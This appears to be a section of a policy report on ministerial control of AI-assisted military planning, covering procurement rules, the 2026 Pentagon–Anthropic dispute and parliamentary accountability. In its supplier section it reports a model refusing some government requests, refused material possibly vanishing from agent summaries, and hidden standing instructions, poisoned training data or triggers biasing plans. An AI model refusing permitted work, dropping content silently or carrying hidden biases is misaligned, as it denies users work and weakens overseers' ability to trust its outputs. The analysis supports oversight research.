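The Pentagon's purchasing route for software has a further weakness. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) ran an imagined AI targeting programme through that route and found plenty of general guidance on responsible AI, but no compulsory planning document or review stage that would turn it into human oversight of the particular system. A programme manager could therefore meet every formal requirement before anyone had decided who may override the software. Planning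 tools that the department buys by the same route would probably have the same gap, and they attract less scrutiny than targeting tools.

### Intelligence agencies

An intelligence assessment given to a defence minister can be subject to different rules from the plan it supports. JSP 936 binds the Ministry of Defence's own staff, including those in Defence Intelligence. GCHQ and the Secret Intelligence Service answer to the Foreign Secretary, so the ministry's rule on labelling AI use does not bind them. If a GCHQ report has no AI label, the Defence Secretary cannot conclude that nobody used AI to produce it.

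CETaS (2024) examined how British national security bodies judge AI from outside companies. Nobody had then proposed a concrete form of assurance that met these bodies' specific needs, even though they had less tolerance for error than most of government. CETaS was also concerned about opaque supply chains and weak security testing. The agencies may have done a good deal of work on this since then, but much of it is likely to be secret.

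The American framework of 2024 barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless a warning made this clear to the reader. The word "solely" limits the protection. If a model writes an assessment and an analyst adds a paragraph from another source, the warning may no longer be required. JSP 936 sets a better condition for labelling, since it requires a label whenever AI helped to make the product, but the American warning would have been more informative. A minister would benefit from both a label on every AI-assisted assessment and a plain statement wherever a key judgement rests on AI output alone.

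### Japan, NATO and international commitments

Japan's Defence AI Vision of 27 November 2026 has a stronger principle on the human role than the policy it replaced. The old policy said that "human involvement must be ensured", while the new one says that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", according to *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*, a Kyodo News report in The Straits Times. The vision also has five principles for using AI, including one that people should keep their own judgement and not accept recommendations blindly. At the same time, the ministry expects AI to turn information into decisions and actions more quickly.

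The new wording rules out a nominal human presence, at least on paper. But "humans" could mean the minister, a general or a duty officer, and the report describes no level of risk at which a decision must pass from one to another. Japan would need more detailed rules for the principle to give a minister power over a plan.

NATO has the same difficulty for a different reason. The six principles for military AI that its members adopted in 2021 leave each government to choose who approves a system, as an alliance of more than 30 states probably has to. The principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. When JSP 936 came out, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification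 standard, which could give members some common evidence.

A British senior officer for AI must be satisfied that any foreign AI the ministry uses meets British policy. But if staff at a NATO headquarters used the alliance's own software to compare options for a plan, a British minister might receive the resulting plan without any British official having assessed the software. A shared certificate would help, provided it covered planning as well as the sorting of images and data.

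Australia had not released detailed procedures for AI-assisted targeting when The Cove published its article. Australian commanders who already work alongside American and British forces may therefore have to apply their allies' broad formulas without national instructions. The article offers five draft procedures that units could adapt in the meantime.

Two international efforts add political commitments that are not legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It commits them to having senior officials oversee military AI with high-consequence applications, which could include planning a war. The other is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries supported the document from the 2024 Seoul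 summit. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, and the United States and China were not among them. A minister can cite these commitments when arguing with officials or allies, but cannot rely on them to stop a system.

### Who approves, who can stop and what the public sees

| Rules | Who approves | What triggers review | Who can stop use | What is public |
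|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's JSP 936 | Officials at three levels; ministers by exception | A new use, or a material change in risk | Staff must halt an unacceptable system; no office named | Part 1, a summary report, ethics panel minutes |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials, for certain weapons | Development and fielding of those weapons | Trained operators, through procedures to deactivate the system | The directive |
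| Japan's 2026 vision | No office reported | No trigger reported | Humans in general, who hold ultimate command | The general policy |
| NATO's principles | Each member decides | Each member decides | Each member decides; systems must allow deactivation | The principles |

A defence minister could probably halt any of these national systems under the general authority of the office, but would first have to know that the system existed and that something was wrong with it. None of these rules guarantees that a minister will hear about a planning tool that officials have rated as moderate risk.

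### Should ministers approve more of these systems?

One argument for delegation is that a minister would not have time to review every new use of AI properly. If each of the 17 British organisations proposed 20 new uses a year, the minister would face 340 decisions. At half an hour each, these would take 170 hours, or more than four working weeks, and half an hour is far too little to judge a test record. The minister would end up signing whatever officials recommended, and the officials could then cite the minister's approval if the system failed.

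Officials who work with a system are also better placed than a minister to notice a fault and switch the system off at any hour. Delay has drawbacks too, and the ethics panel's members urged the ministry to consider the ethical risks of not using AI. While a planning tool awaits a minister's approval, tired staff cannot use it to find options they have missed, such as a second harbour.

Those who favour ministerial approval can reply that some of these decisions are political even though they look technical. JSP 936 makes the senior officer for AI responsible for ensuring that staff identify and manage the risks of trading ethical concerns against military effectiveness. Choosing a scoring rule can involve this kind of trade.

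A team that wants to use a tool also has an incentive to believe in its own safeguards, even when it acts in good faith, because a lower residual risk rating brings quicker approval from people nearer to the project. JSP 936 offers a partial remedy. It recommends, but does not require, that large or risky projects have a way to obtain independent ethics assurance.

British ministers already make personal decisions in another secret and technical field. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a secretary of state decides whether to issue a warrant to intercept someone's communications, and a judicial commissioner must approve the decision. Secrecy and complexity therefore do not make personal approval impossible. But a warrant authorises particular surveillance for a stated purpose, so issuing one is more like approving a single military plan than approving software that will help to write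 hundreds.

Both sides can cite an early failure of automation. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. CNAS notes that people were in the loop both times but did not fully understand how the system worked. It adds that after the second incident the armed forces effectively stopped using Patriot for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. A minister's approval would not have given the operators that understanding. But the consequences went well beyond the units concerned, which is a reason to involve someone responsible for the whole campaign before such a system enters service.

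The arguments for delegation are stronger than those against it for most military AI, including most logistics software. They are weakest for tools that write or rank the options a minister will later choose from. A residual rating measures the likelihood and severity of harm from such a tool, so it can be low even when the tool strongly influences what the minister sees.

A ministry could deal with this by telling the minister about any tool that ranks options for ministerial decisions, whatever its rating, without sending every system up for approval. One page would be enough to explain what the tool is for, what criteria it uses to rank options and who can switch it off. In the sea deployment, if the minister had received a note in January explaining that the software ranked plans by speed, he or she could have objected long before the tanks were loaded.

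## How much control do AI suppliers have over a ministry's systems?

Officials need to know how a planning tool behaves before they can tell a minister how it ranks options, but the company that made the model usually knows more about this than they do. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, fought in two courts over how much power a supplier has. The court papers are the best public evidence on the question, although they cover only one company and one customer.

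### How a supplier can shape a plan without seeing it

A supplier exerts much of its influence before anyone in the ministry uses the model. During training, the company chooses the material the model learns from and the kinds of answer it reinforces. If those choices biased a model against anything provocative, it might rank a visible naval escort low in every plan it drafted, even if nobody at the company knew that the sea deployment existed.

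Training also affects what a model refuses to do. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan commentary, the appeal record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted material about violence. A person who types a request can see the refusal, but when software agents pass tasks to one another, an intercept that the model refused to process might be missing from the summary that planners read.

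A supplier can also add standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's question and which the user may never see. A short prompt more than halved the escalation score in Elbaum and Panter's war game, so a few hidden lines could bias a comparison of courses of action. An update can suddenly change a ranking, and officials cannot find out why if the supplier withholds the logs. Whoever hosts the model can switch it off, and the possibility of losing the service gives a supplier bargaining power.

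*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* also describes a slower effect, in which staff adapt their habits to a dominant model. For example, planners who find that the model handles deception badly may stop asking for plans that use deception.

A supplier's power depends heavily on how the ministry installs the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see the department's prompts or alter or shut down a model in use. A deployed model stayed the same until a new one replaced it, and the department and its cloud providers tested each replacement first. Anthropic therefore influenced the model mainly through training.

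The commercial version gives Anthropic more power, because its safeguards can detect activity that the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene. In 2025 that version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. A defence ministry that bought the commercial version for its planners could meet similar refusals during a crisis.

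### What the Pentagon demanded and Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for defence work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

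In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

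Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had other suppliers who would never hold "veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the threat to use the Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the threatened designation treated it as a danger.

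Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Anthropic received his formal determination, dated 3 March, on 4 March. That day Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

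Neither contested use was campaign planning, so Anthropic's terms would have allowed staff to draft the sea deployment with Claude. Michael has since described broader limits, telling CNBC on 20 November that the terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A ban on battlefield management applications could cover some planning software. Lin's account of the defence terms is the better guide because it rests on evidence that both sides could challenge.

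Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He said its leaders told the department in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control over operational decisions beyond the two prohibitions. But if exceptions worked as Michael described, a minister in a crisis could have had to wait for a company executive to approve one.

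### Where the case stands in December 2026

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company challenged it in two courts. In August, Lin ruled against the department on the designation it had made under a law about an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

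The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the law behind it covers manipulation by "any person", and that the majority held that it depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the judges relied on possible updates and on past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

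Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Both rulings stand for now. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's order blocks the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have decided on the request by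 early December.

The majority was right that training can shape a model's behaviour long after the supplier has lost access to it. But every supplier trains its models, so the same reasoning could apply to any of them. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

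### Who should set the limits?

The government's main argument is about democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can question a Secretary of Defense, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026) makes a practical version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank sympathetic to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses, commanders can't be sure what the software will do.

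Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He argued that a company need not provide a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and that it knows how its own models fail. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Anthropic's technical and political objections deserve different treatment. The claim that Claude is too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare is like a manufacturer's warning that an aircraft is unsafe above a certain speed. Tests could support or refute it, and a minister would be foolish to ignore it. The claim that surveillance law is out of date is a political judgement. The company is entitled to make that judgement and to refuse the work, but elected politicians have to decide what the law should be.

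Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). So the two sides disagreed mainly about who could hold the department to these limits, and less about the limits themselves. A contractual prohibition would still apply after a change of policy or Secretary. Under "any lawful use", a Secretary could remove the limit on autonomous weapons by rewriting the department's policy.

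The two principles are compatible when a company states its limits before signing a contract and the government can buy elsewhere, but they conflict once the armed forces depend on the product. A company that withdrew a planning tool while the convoy was at sea would be interfering in an operation, whatever its reasons. Anthropic did not do this. Michael complained that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but he identified no attempt to stop it, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

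### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo that Lin describes, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was criticising a direct competitor on the day he lost the customer, so his remark is poor evidence of how well the layer works.

Anthropic relied on a contractual promise and could not see whether the department kept it, whereas a technical safety layer can block a request as it arrives. A supplier that runs such a layer could therefore have more day-to-day control than Anthropic had under its stricter contract, even if the supplier's own contract allows "all lawful uses".

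Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised concerns like his. The January order applied to every AI contract, so those suppliers have presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause. The clause governs what the department may ask a model to do but does not guarantee that the model will do it.

### Australia and Europe

Chris Crozier, the Australian defence department's chief AI and information officer, told a parliamentary committee that the department relies on the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, to "broker" its access to the most advanced models, iTnews reports. He called the models' capabilities "absolutely essential to maintain the sovereignty of this nation" and said the department had to maintain its relationships with the companies that make the models.

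A single expert agency acting as broker can negotiate better terms than a dozen headquarters, and can check a model's security once for all of them. But it also puts another organisation between the minister and the facts. If an update changed a ranking, Australian planners might have to ask the Directorate why, and the Directorate would have to ask the company.

European ministries that use American software depend on the American government as well as on the supplier. NATO's Maven system comes from Palantir, a major US military contractor. Hegseth's order of 27 February required all such contractors to end commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the American armed forces. If a European planning tool from one of these contractors had used Claude, the customer could have lost the model because of a dispute it had no part in. Lin blocked the order a month later, but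 a ministry needs its software to keep working in the meantime.

Constantin (2026) comments in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the fight "could not take this shape" in Europe. One difference is that a European minister could cancel a contract with an American company but could not threaten it with the Defense Production Act. A small country may have almost no leverage beyond the contract, so the contract's terms matter even more.

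### Six controls and how to secure them

A ministry can turn each of the six controls in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* into a contract term or a software feature. The paper argues for a particular design, which one of its two authors promotes through an institute named after the design. It reports no tests and does not disclose the design's inner workings. The measures in this table go further than those in the paper.

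| Control | Contract term | Technical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: which outputs may inform which actions | The parties agree permitted uses before signing | Labels stop a forecast of enemy intentions from entering a transport schedule unnoticed |
| Routing: which model or person gets each task | The ministry may send any task to a rival's model | The ministry's own software assigns tasks and puts all answers in one format |
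| Version: which model runs, and when it changes | The supplier gives notice of updates and supports old versions for a fixed period | The ministry stores each version and runs old and new side by side |
| Constraint: what the system refuses or refers upwards | The supplier discloses known refusals and standing instructions | The ministry keeps its own limits outside the model and tests for unexpected refusals |
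| Audit: who can reconstruct a result | The ministry owns the logs, and its auditors may question the supplier | The ministry's computers store prompts, settings and answers |
| Action: who approves a recommendation | The supplier has no part in approving operations | The model cannot issue an order without an authorised person |

Control over a model's constraints is the hardest kind for a ministry to secure. A ministry can add a limit by checking the model's output, but it cannot easily remove a tendency to refuse that came from training. The Pentagon made this point when it told Lin that Anthropic might alter a model in advance, whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that accepting Hegseth's terms would not have saved the company. It also means his "any lawful use" clause could not have given him the assurance he wanted without thorough testing.

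The paper's test of dependence is whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. By that standard, the Pentagon was in difficulty in February. Hegseth called Anthropic a national security risk and in the same statement required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

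### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is to use several suppliers, and Japan's new defence AI policy also opposes dependence on just one. But each model needs its own tests after every update. If a 1 per cent limit on failures requires 300 trials without a failure, three suppliers that each update four times a year would require 3,600 trials a year. At half an hour per trial, judging them would take 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one full-time planner. Switching suppliers during a crisis is also difficult because the replacement model may rank the same courses of action differently. Models from different suppliers can also fail together if they run on the same company's cloud.

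The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so a ministry can run its own copy, which no supplier can then withdraw or change remotely. Crozier told the Australian committee that a good open-weight model with an excellent "harness", the software that connects it to an organisation's data and systems, would give "a tremendous outcome", but he offered no figures to support this. The ministry would have to build and maintain the harness, buy the computers and find engineers, who are already scarce in British defence. The model would still reflect the developer's training choices, and the ministry could not detect poisoned training data or a hidden trigger just by having the weights.

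A state-owned model would give a government control over training as well, but it would be the most expensive remedy because the state would have to pay for data, computing and repeated retraining to keep up. It would also compete for staff with companies such as Anthropic, which CNBC valued at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November. Britain's new AI taskforce has £100m for all its work. A small model for one job, such as estimating loading times, is more realistic. Even then, the officials who trained it would know things about it that the minister did not.

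Keeping the same model until the ministry accepts a new one is probably the cheapest measure. Claude Gov already worked this way. The ministry goes without improvements while it waits, and an old model may have security weaknesses or lack recent information, such as the closure of a harbour last year. Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new models makes waiting harder. A sensible compromise would be to keep one version for the length of an operation and test its successor in the meantime.

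For most ministries, fixed versions and their own logs are worth having first, because they cost little and make every later investigation easier. A second supplier is worth the extra testing for tools an operation could not do without. The second supplier's tool need not be as good as the first if staff have practised with it.

### Control by the ministry and control by the minister

A ministry could hold all six controls without its minister holding any of them. An engineer in a programme office might choose the software version, write its standing instructions and set when it refers a question to a person. That engineer could remove a warning about escalation because planners found it annoying, without the supplier having any influence over the change or the minister ever hearing of it.

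Winning an "any lawful use" clause makes this more important, because it removes a limit that officials could not change by themselves. That leaves the ministry's own rules, and under Britain's JSP 936 officials approve most uses of AI. Hegseth negotiated with Anthropic in person, exercising more direct control over a supplier than most ministers ever do, but this did not help him see which assumptions in a particular plan had come from Claude.

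Suppliers can influence a minister through advisory panels as well as through their software. In September Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel to identify future military capabilities. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok model on GenAI.mil, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which supplies part of Thunderforge. Three watchdog groups have sued over the panel's secrecy. On 23 November a judge called its activities "entirely opaque" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*. MITRE, the non-profit company running the project, says that contributing to it gives nobody an advantage in government purchasing. But a panel that advises on which capabilities to buy can favour its members' products before any company submits a bid.

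## How can parliament hold a minister to account for AI-assisted plans?

In a parliamentary system, the minister has to defend an AI-assisted plan when it fails, even though a supplier, a programme engineer and a planning staff may all have shaped it. This duty is called ministerial responsibility, and it differs from legal guilt.

### Explaining, correcting and resigning

Britain's Ministerial Code requires ministers to account to Parliament for everything their departments do. They must give Parliament accurate information and correct any mistake at the earliest opportunity. A minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should offer to resign. The prime minister enforces the code, so a minister usually needs the prime minister's support to stay in office.

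Ministers sometimes resign over failures that were not their fault. Lord Carrington, the Foreign Secretary, resigned in April 1982, three days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. The Defence Secretary, John Nott, also offered to resign, but Margaret Thatcher refused. Carrington's resignation calmed an angry House of Commons, but it did not explain why the intelligence assessments had missed the invasion. The Franks inquiry, which had access to secret papers, later explained this and concluded that the government was not to blame for Argentina's decision.

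The duty to correct mistakes depends on what officials tell the minister. Amber Rudd resigned as Home Secretary in April 2018 after wrongly telling a Commons committee that her department had no targets for removing illegal immigrants. An official review found that her staff had failed to give her the right information. Similarly, a defence minister could tell parliament that experienced planners chose the deep-water port in an AI-assisted plan because officials sincerely believed they had. If a log shows that software ranked the ports and nobody checked the ranking, the minister has to correct the record, but can do so only if somebody reads the log.

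Some parliaments also vote before a deployment. The German Bundestag must approve armed missions abroad, and the government's request has to state the mission's purpose, area, legal basis, duration, cost and maximum number of troops. Members would not learn from these details that software had compared the options. British governments can send forces without a vote, although David Cameron dropped plans to strike Syria in August 2013 after the Commons voted against them.

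### Political blame and criminal guilt

Parliament can punish a minister politically without proving personal fault, but courts require proof of it. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. The test is harder to meet for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A minister who never asked how a planning system worked might therefore deserve to lose office but face little risk of prosecution.

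Prosecutions for command responsibility are rare. Australia's Criminal Code recognises the doctrine, but Gray (2022) notes that nobody had ever used the provision. It would not cover most bad plans anyway, because a planning mistake such as choosing the wrong harbour is not a crime. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, argue that AI tools make accountability harder by blurring the line between human and machine decisions. Some commentators would respond by imposing strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

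A state can be liable even when no individual is. In a policy brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a collection funded by the Australian government, University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks argues that a state that wrongly uses force because of an AI error has probably broken international law, unless it made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or had another recognised legal excuse. Evidence of how carefully a ministry checked its software could therefore matter to international lawyers as well as to parliament.

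### A Secretary who answers to a president

The US Secretary of Defense cannot sit in Congress, and Congress cannot remove a Secretary by a vote of no confidence. The president can dismiss the Secretary at any time, but Congress can remove one only if the House of Representatives impeaches and two-thirds of the Senate convicts. The House has impeached only one head of the war or defence department, William Belknap, in a corruption case in 1876. He had already resigned, and the Senate acquitted him.

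In May 2004 Donald Rumsfeld told Congress that he took full responsibility for American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. President Bush refused his two offers to resign, and Rumsfeld stayed in office until late 2006.

Congress has other powers that most parliaments lack. It writes the defence budget in detail, can put conditions on spending, and has large committee staffs with security clearances. It could refuse to fund a planning system until the Pentagon disclosed how the system ranked options. British members of parliament question the Defence Secretary regularly, but most of them normally belong to the governing party. An American committee is therefore better able to get the facts about a plan, provided its majority wants to challenge the president.

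### Is there a gap in responsibility?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the phrase "responsibility gap" for a problem with machines that learn. Their makers and operators cannot fully predict what they will do, so it can seem unfair to hold any of these people responsible for the result. Planning adds the "problem of many hands", which is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each do a small part. The sea deployment left a loaded convoy outside a closed port, which none of the people involved intended. A company had trained the model, an engineer had chosen the scoring rule, a planner had typed the request, a colonel had picked three options, and the minister had signed.

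cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a think-tank paper, claims that language models in military use create accountability gaps that existing law cannot close. It calls the evidence about the models' behaviour preliminary. It is more persuasive when it adds political resistance to accountability to the familiar reasons why human oversight fails.

The usual answer is that office-holders remain answerable whatever tools they use. The International Committee of the Red Cross's report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* maintains that legal responsibility for an attack rests with individuals and their commanders, who cannot transfer it to a program. In her brief, Toni Erskine similarly argues that responsibility for starting a war remains with political and military leaders and the relevant executive and legislative bodies, and she wants governments to state this explicitly.

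In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that language models imitate deliberation so well that people may credit them with judgement and feel "off the moral hook" themselves. Leaders might therefore need reminding that they are still responsible. On this account, the responsibility gap is an illusion that is convenient for the people in charge.

This reply is strong in the case of ministers, because a British minister already answers for thousands of decisions made by people he or she has never met. Ministerial responsibility has never depended on personal control, so replacing one of those people with software does not change the minister's duty to Parliament.

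But blaming someone who lacked knowledge and control may correct very little. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It discusses ordinary users who supervise AI agents without the authority or resources to do so properly, and argues that the companies that build and deploy the agents should share that work. Ministers have far more power than those users, including the power to demand answers. Even so, if the minister resigned over the closed port, a successor would inherit the same scoring rule and staff habits, and the next plan could fail in the same way.

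The ICRC describes how people can lose control without choosing to give it up. A complex system may merge several steps that people used to take separately into one output, which the user then approves or rejects. When the steps were separate, an inquiry could question the officer responsible for each one.

The argument about office establishes who has to answer to parliament, while the objection is about whether answering will prevent the next failure. Parliament can address both by asking what the minister knew and what the minister did to find out how the plan was made. Ignorance is a poor excuse for a minister who never asked for the rejected options. If the minister asked and got a false answer, the excuse is better, and parliament needs to find out who supplied that answer.

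### Proxy responsibility

Mitja Sienknecht, a political scientist at the European University Viadrina, accepts that a responsibility gap exists and proposes filling it with "proxy responsibility". Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* starts from the fact that an AI system can influence a decision to use force but cannot be morally responsible for it. The system's opacity and the number of people involved also prevent anyone from assigning its contribution to a single person. Somebody must therefore take responsibility for that contribution on the system's behalf, as a parent answers for damage done by a small child.

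People cannot reasonably accept this role for a system they don't understand, so Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body to create the conditions in which they can. According to the brief on the proposal, the body would include specialists in law, ethics and technology, members of civil society, developers, integrators and decision-makers. It would be part of the military, with strong links to politics, law and business, and would advise those deciding whether to use force.

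For the sea deployment, such a body might examine the ranking tool months before any crisis and name an official to vouch that its scoring followed the minister's guidance. If the tool then favoured speed over everything else, parliament would know whom to question. The official would also have a personal reason to study the tool, which perhaps nobody involved had before.

Sienknecht's proposal has weaknesses as democratic control. A body that only advises can be ignored, or a minister can use its approval to deflect blame. Its members would include developers and decision-makers, who might end up reviewing their own work. Sienknecht calls it a mechanism for democratic oversight, but a panel inside the military would need a duty to report to parliament to be one. The proposal is also theoretical and has not been tried. Its value is that it adds a knowledgeable person, below the minister,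 who must answer questions, while the minister remains responsible for the plan.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case of automated government going wrong. From 2015 the government used software to look for welfare overpayments. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported.

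Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. The calculation assigned that person A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 with no earnings, and so produced a false debt. The law based payments on income in each fortnight, which an annual average could not establish. The calculation was simple arithmetic and involved no machine learning.

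Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the income averaging proposed for Australia's Robodebt scheme was not lawful. In February 2015, officials briefed Scott Morrison, then Social Services Minister, that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards indicated that no new legislation was needed. A royal commission later found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected this finding.

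People who received the debt notices exposed the fault, with help from community lawyers. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher and more public body, but the department did not appeal and kept using the method on everyone else. The Ombudsman also investigated that year, but the commission found that officials had misled the office. The government did not concede a test case until November 2019.

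Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7bn from about 433,000 people. The government repaid or cancelled the debts, and the royal commission's report of July 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". No minister resigned over it. Stuart Robert, who ran the responsible department in the scheme's last years, confidently defended its figures to parliament and the public. He later told the commission that he had privately doubted them, but had defended them because cabinet ministers must support government policy.

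### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay years of childcare benefits, sometimes over a missing signature. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to choose which claims officials should check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality.

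The software contributed to the harm, but so did officials, who chose to demand full repayment for small errors. The country's highest administrative court accepted their reading of the law until 2019. An audit of the model alone would have missed much of the harm, and an audit of a planning system can likewise miss how staff use its rankings.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, warned in a memo that it had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors disregarded her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. The National Ombudsman published a critical report in August 2017. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, while journalists and a lawyer for the parents gathered evidence. Omtzigt belonged to a governing party, so his questions brought him into conflict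 with his own side.

A parliamentary committee described the affair as an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. An election was already due in March, and Mark Rutte returned as prime minister. The government also began sending parliament the official advice behind many of its letters and bills. This may have done more for accountability than the resignation, because members could compare what ministers said with the advice they had received.

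In both countries, a government lawyer identified the problem in writing years before ministers admitted it, but these internal records did not help the victims until someone outside the department obtained them.

### Why a war plan is harder to expose

The victims of the two welfare schemes knew something was wrong because they received letters demanding money. Even if only one in 1,000 Robodebt recipients had challenged the debt, there would have been more than 400 challenges, enough for a lawyer to notice a pattern. The sea deployment happens only once, so there would be no such pattern. The people it harms may be soldiers under orders or foreigners with no access to the country's courts, and nobody will tell them that software ranked a harbour fifth.

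The comparison is less discouraging in one respect. Everybody can see a convoy stuck outside a port, so secrecy would mainly hide the cause, and parliament would at least know it had something to investigate.

However, even a large defence failure can stay hidden for years. In February 2022 a British official accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The Ministry of Defence discovered this in August 2023. A court order then prevented anyone from reporting the leak, or the order itself, until July 2025. The parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies did not know about the leak. The secrecy was meant to protect lives, but it also kept Parliament from debating a costly government programme for almost two years.

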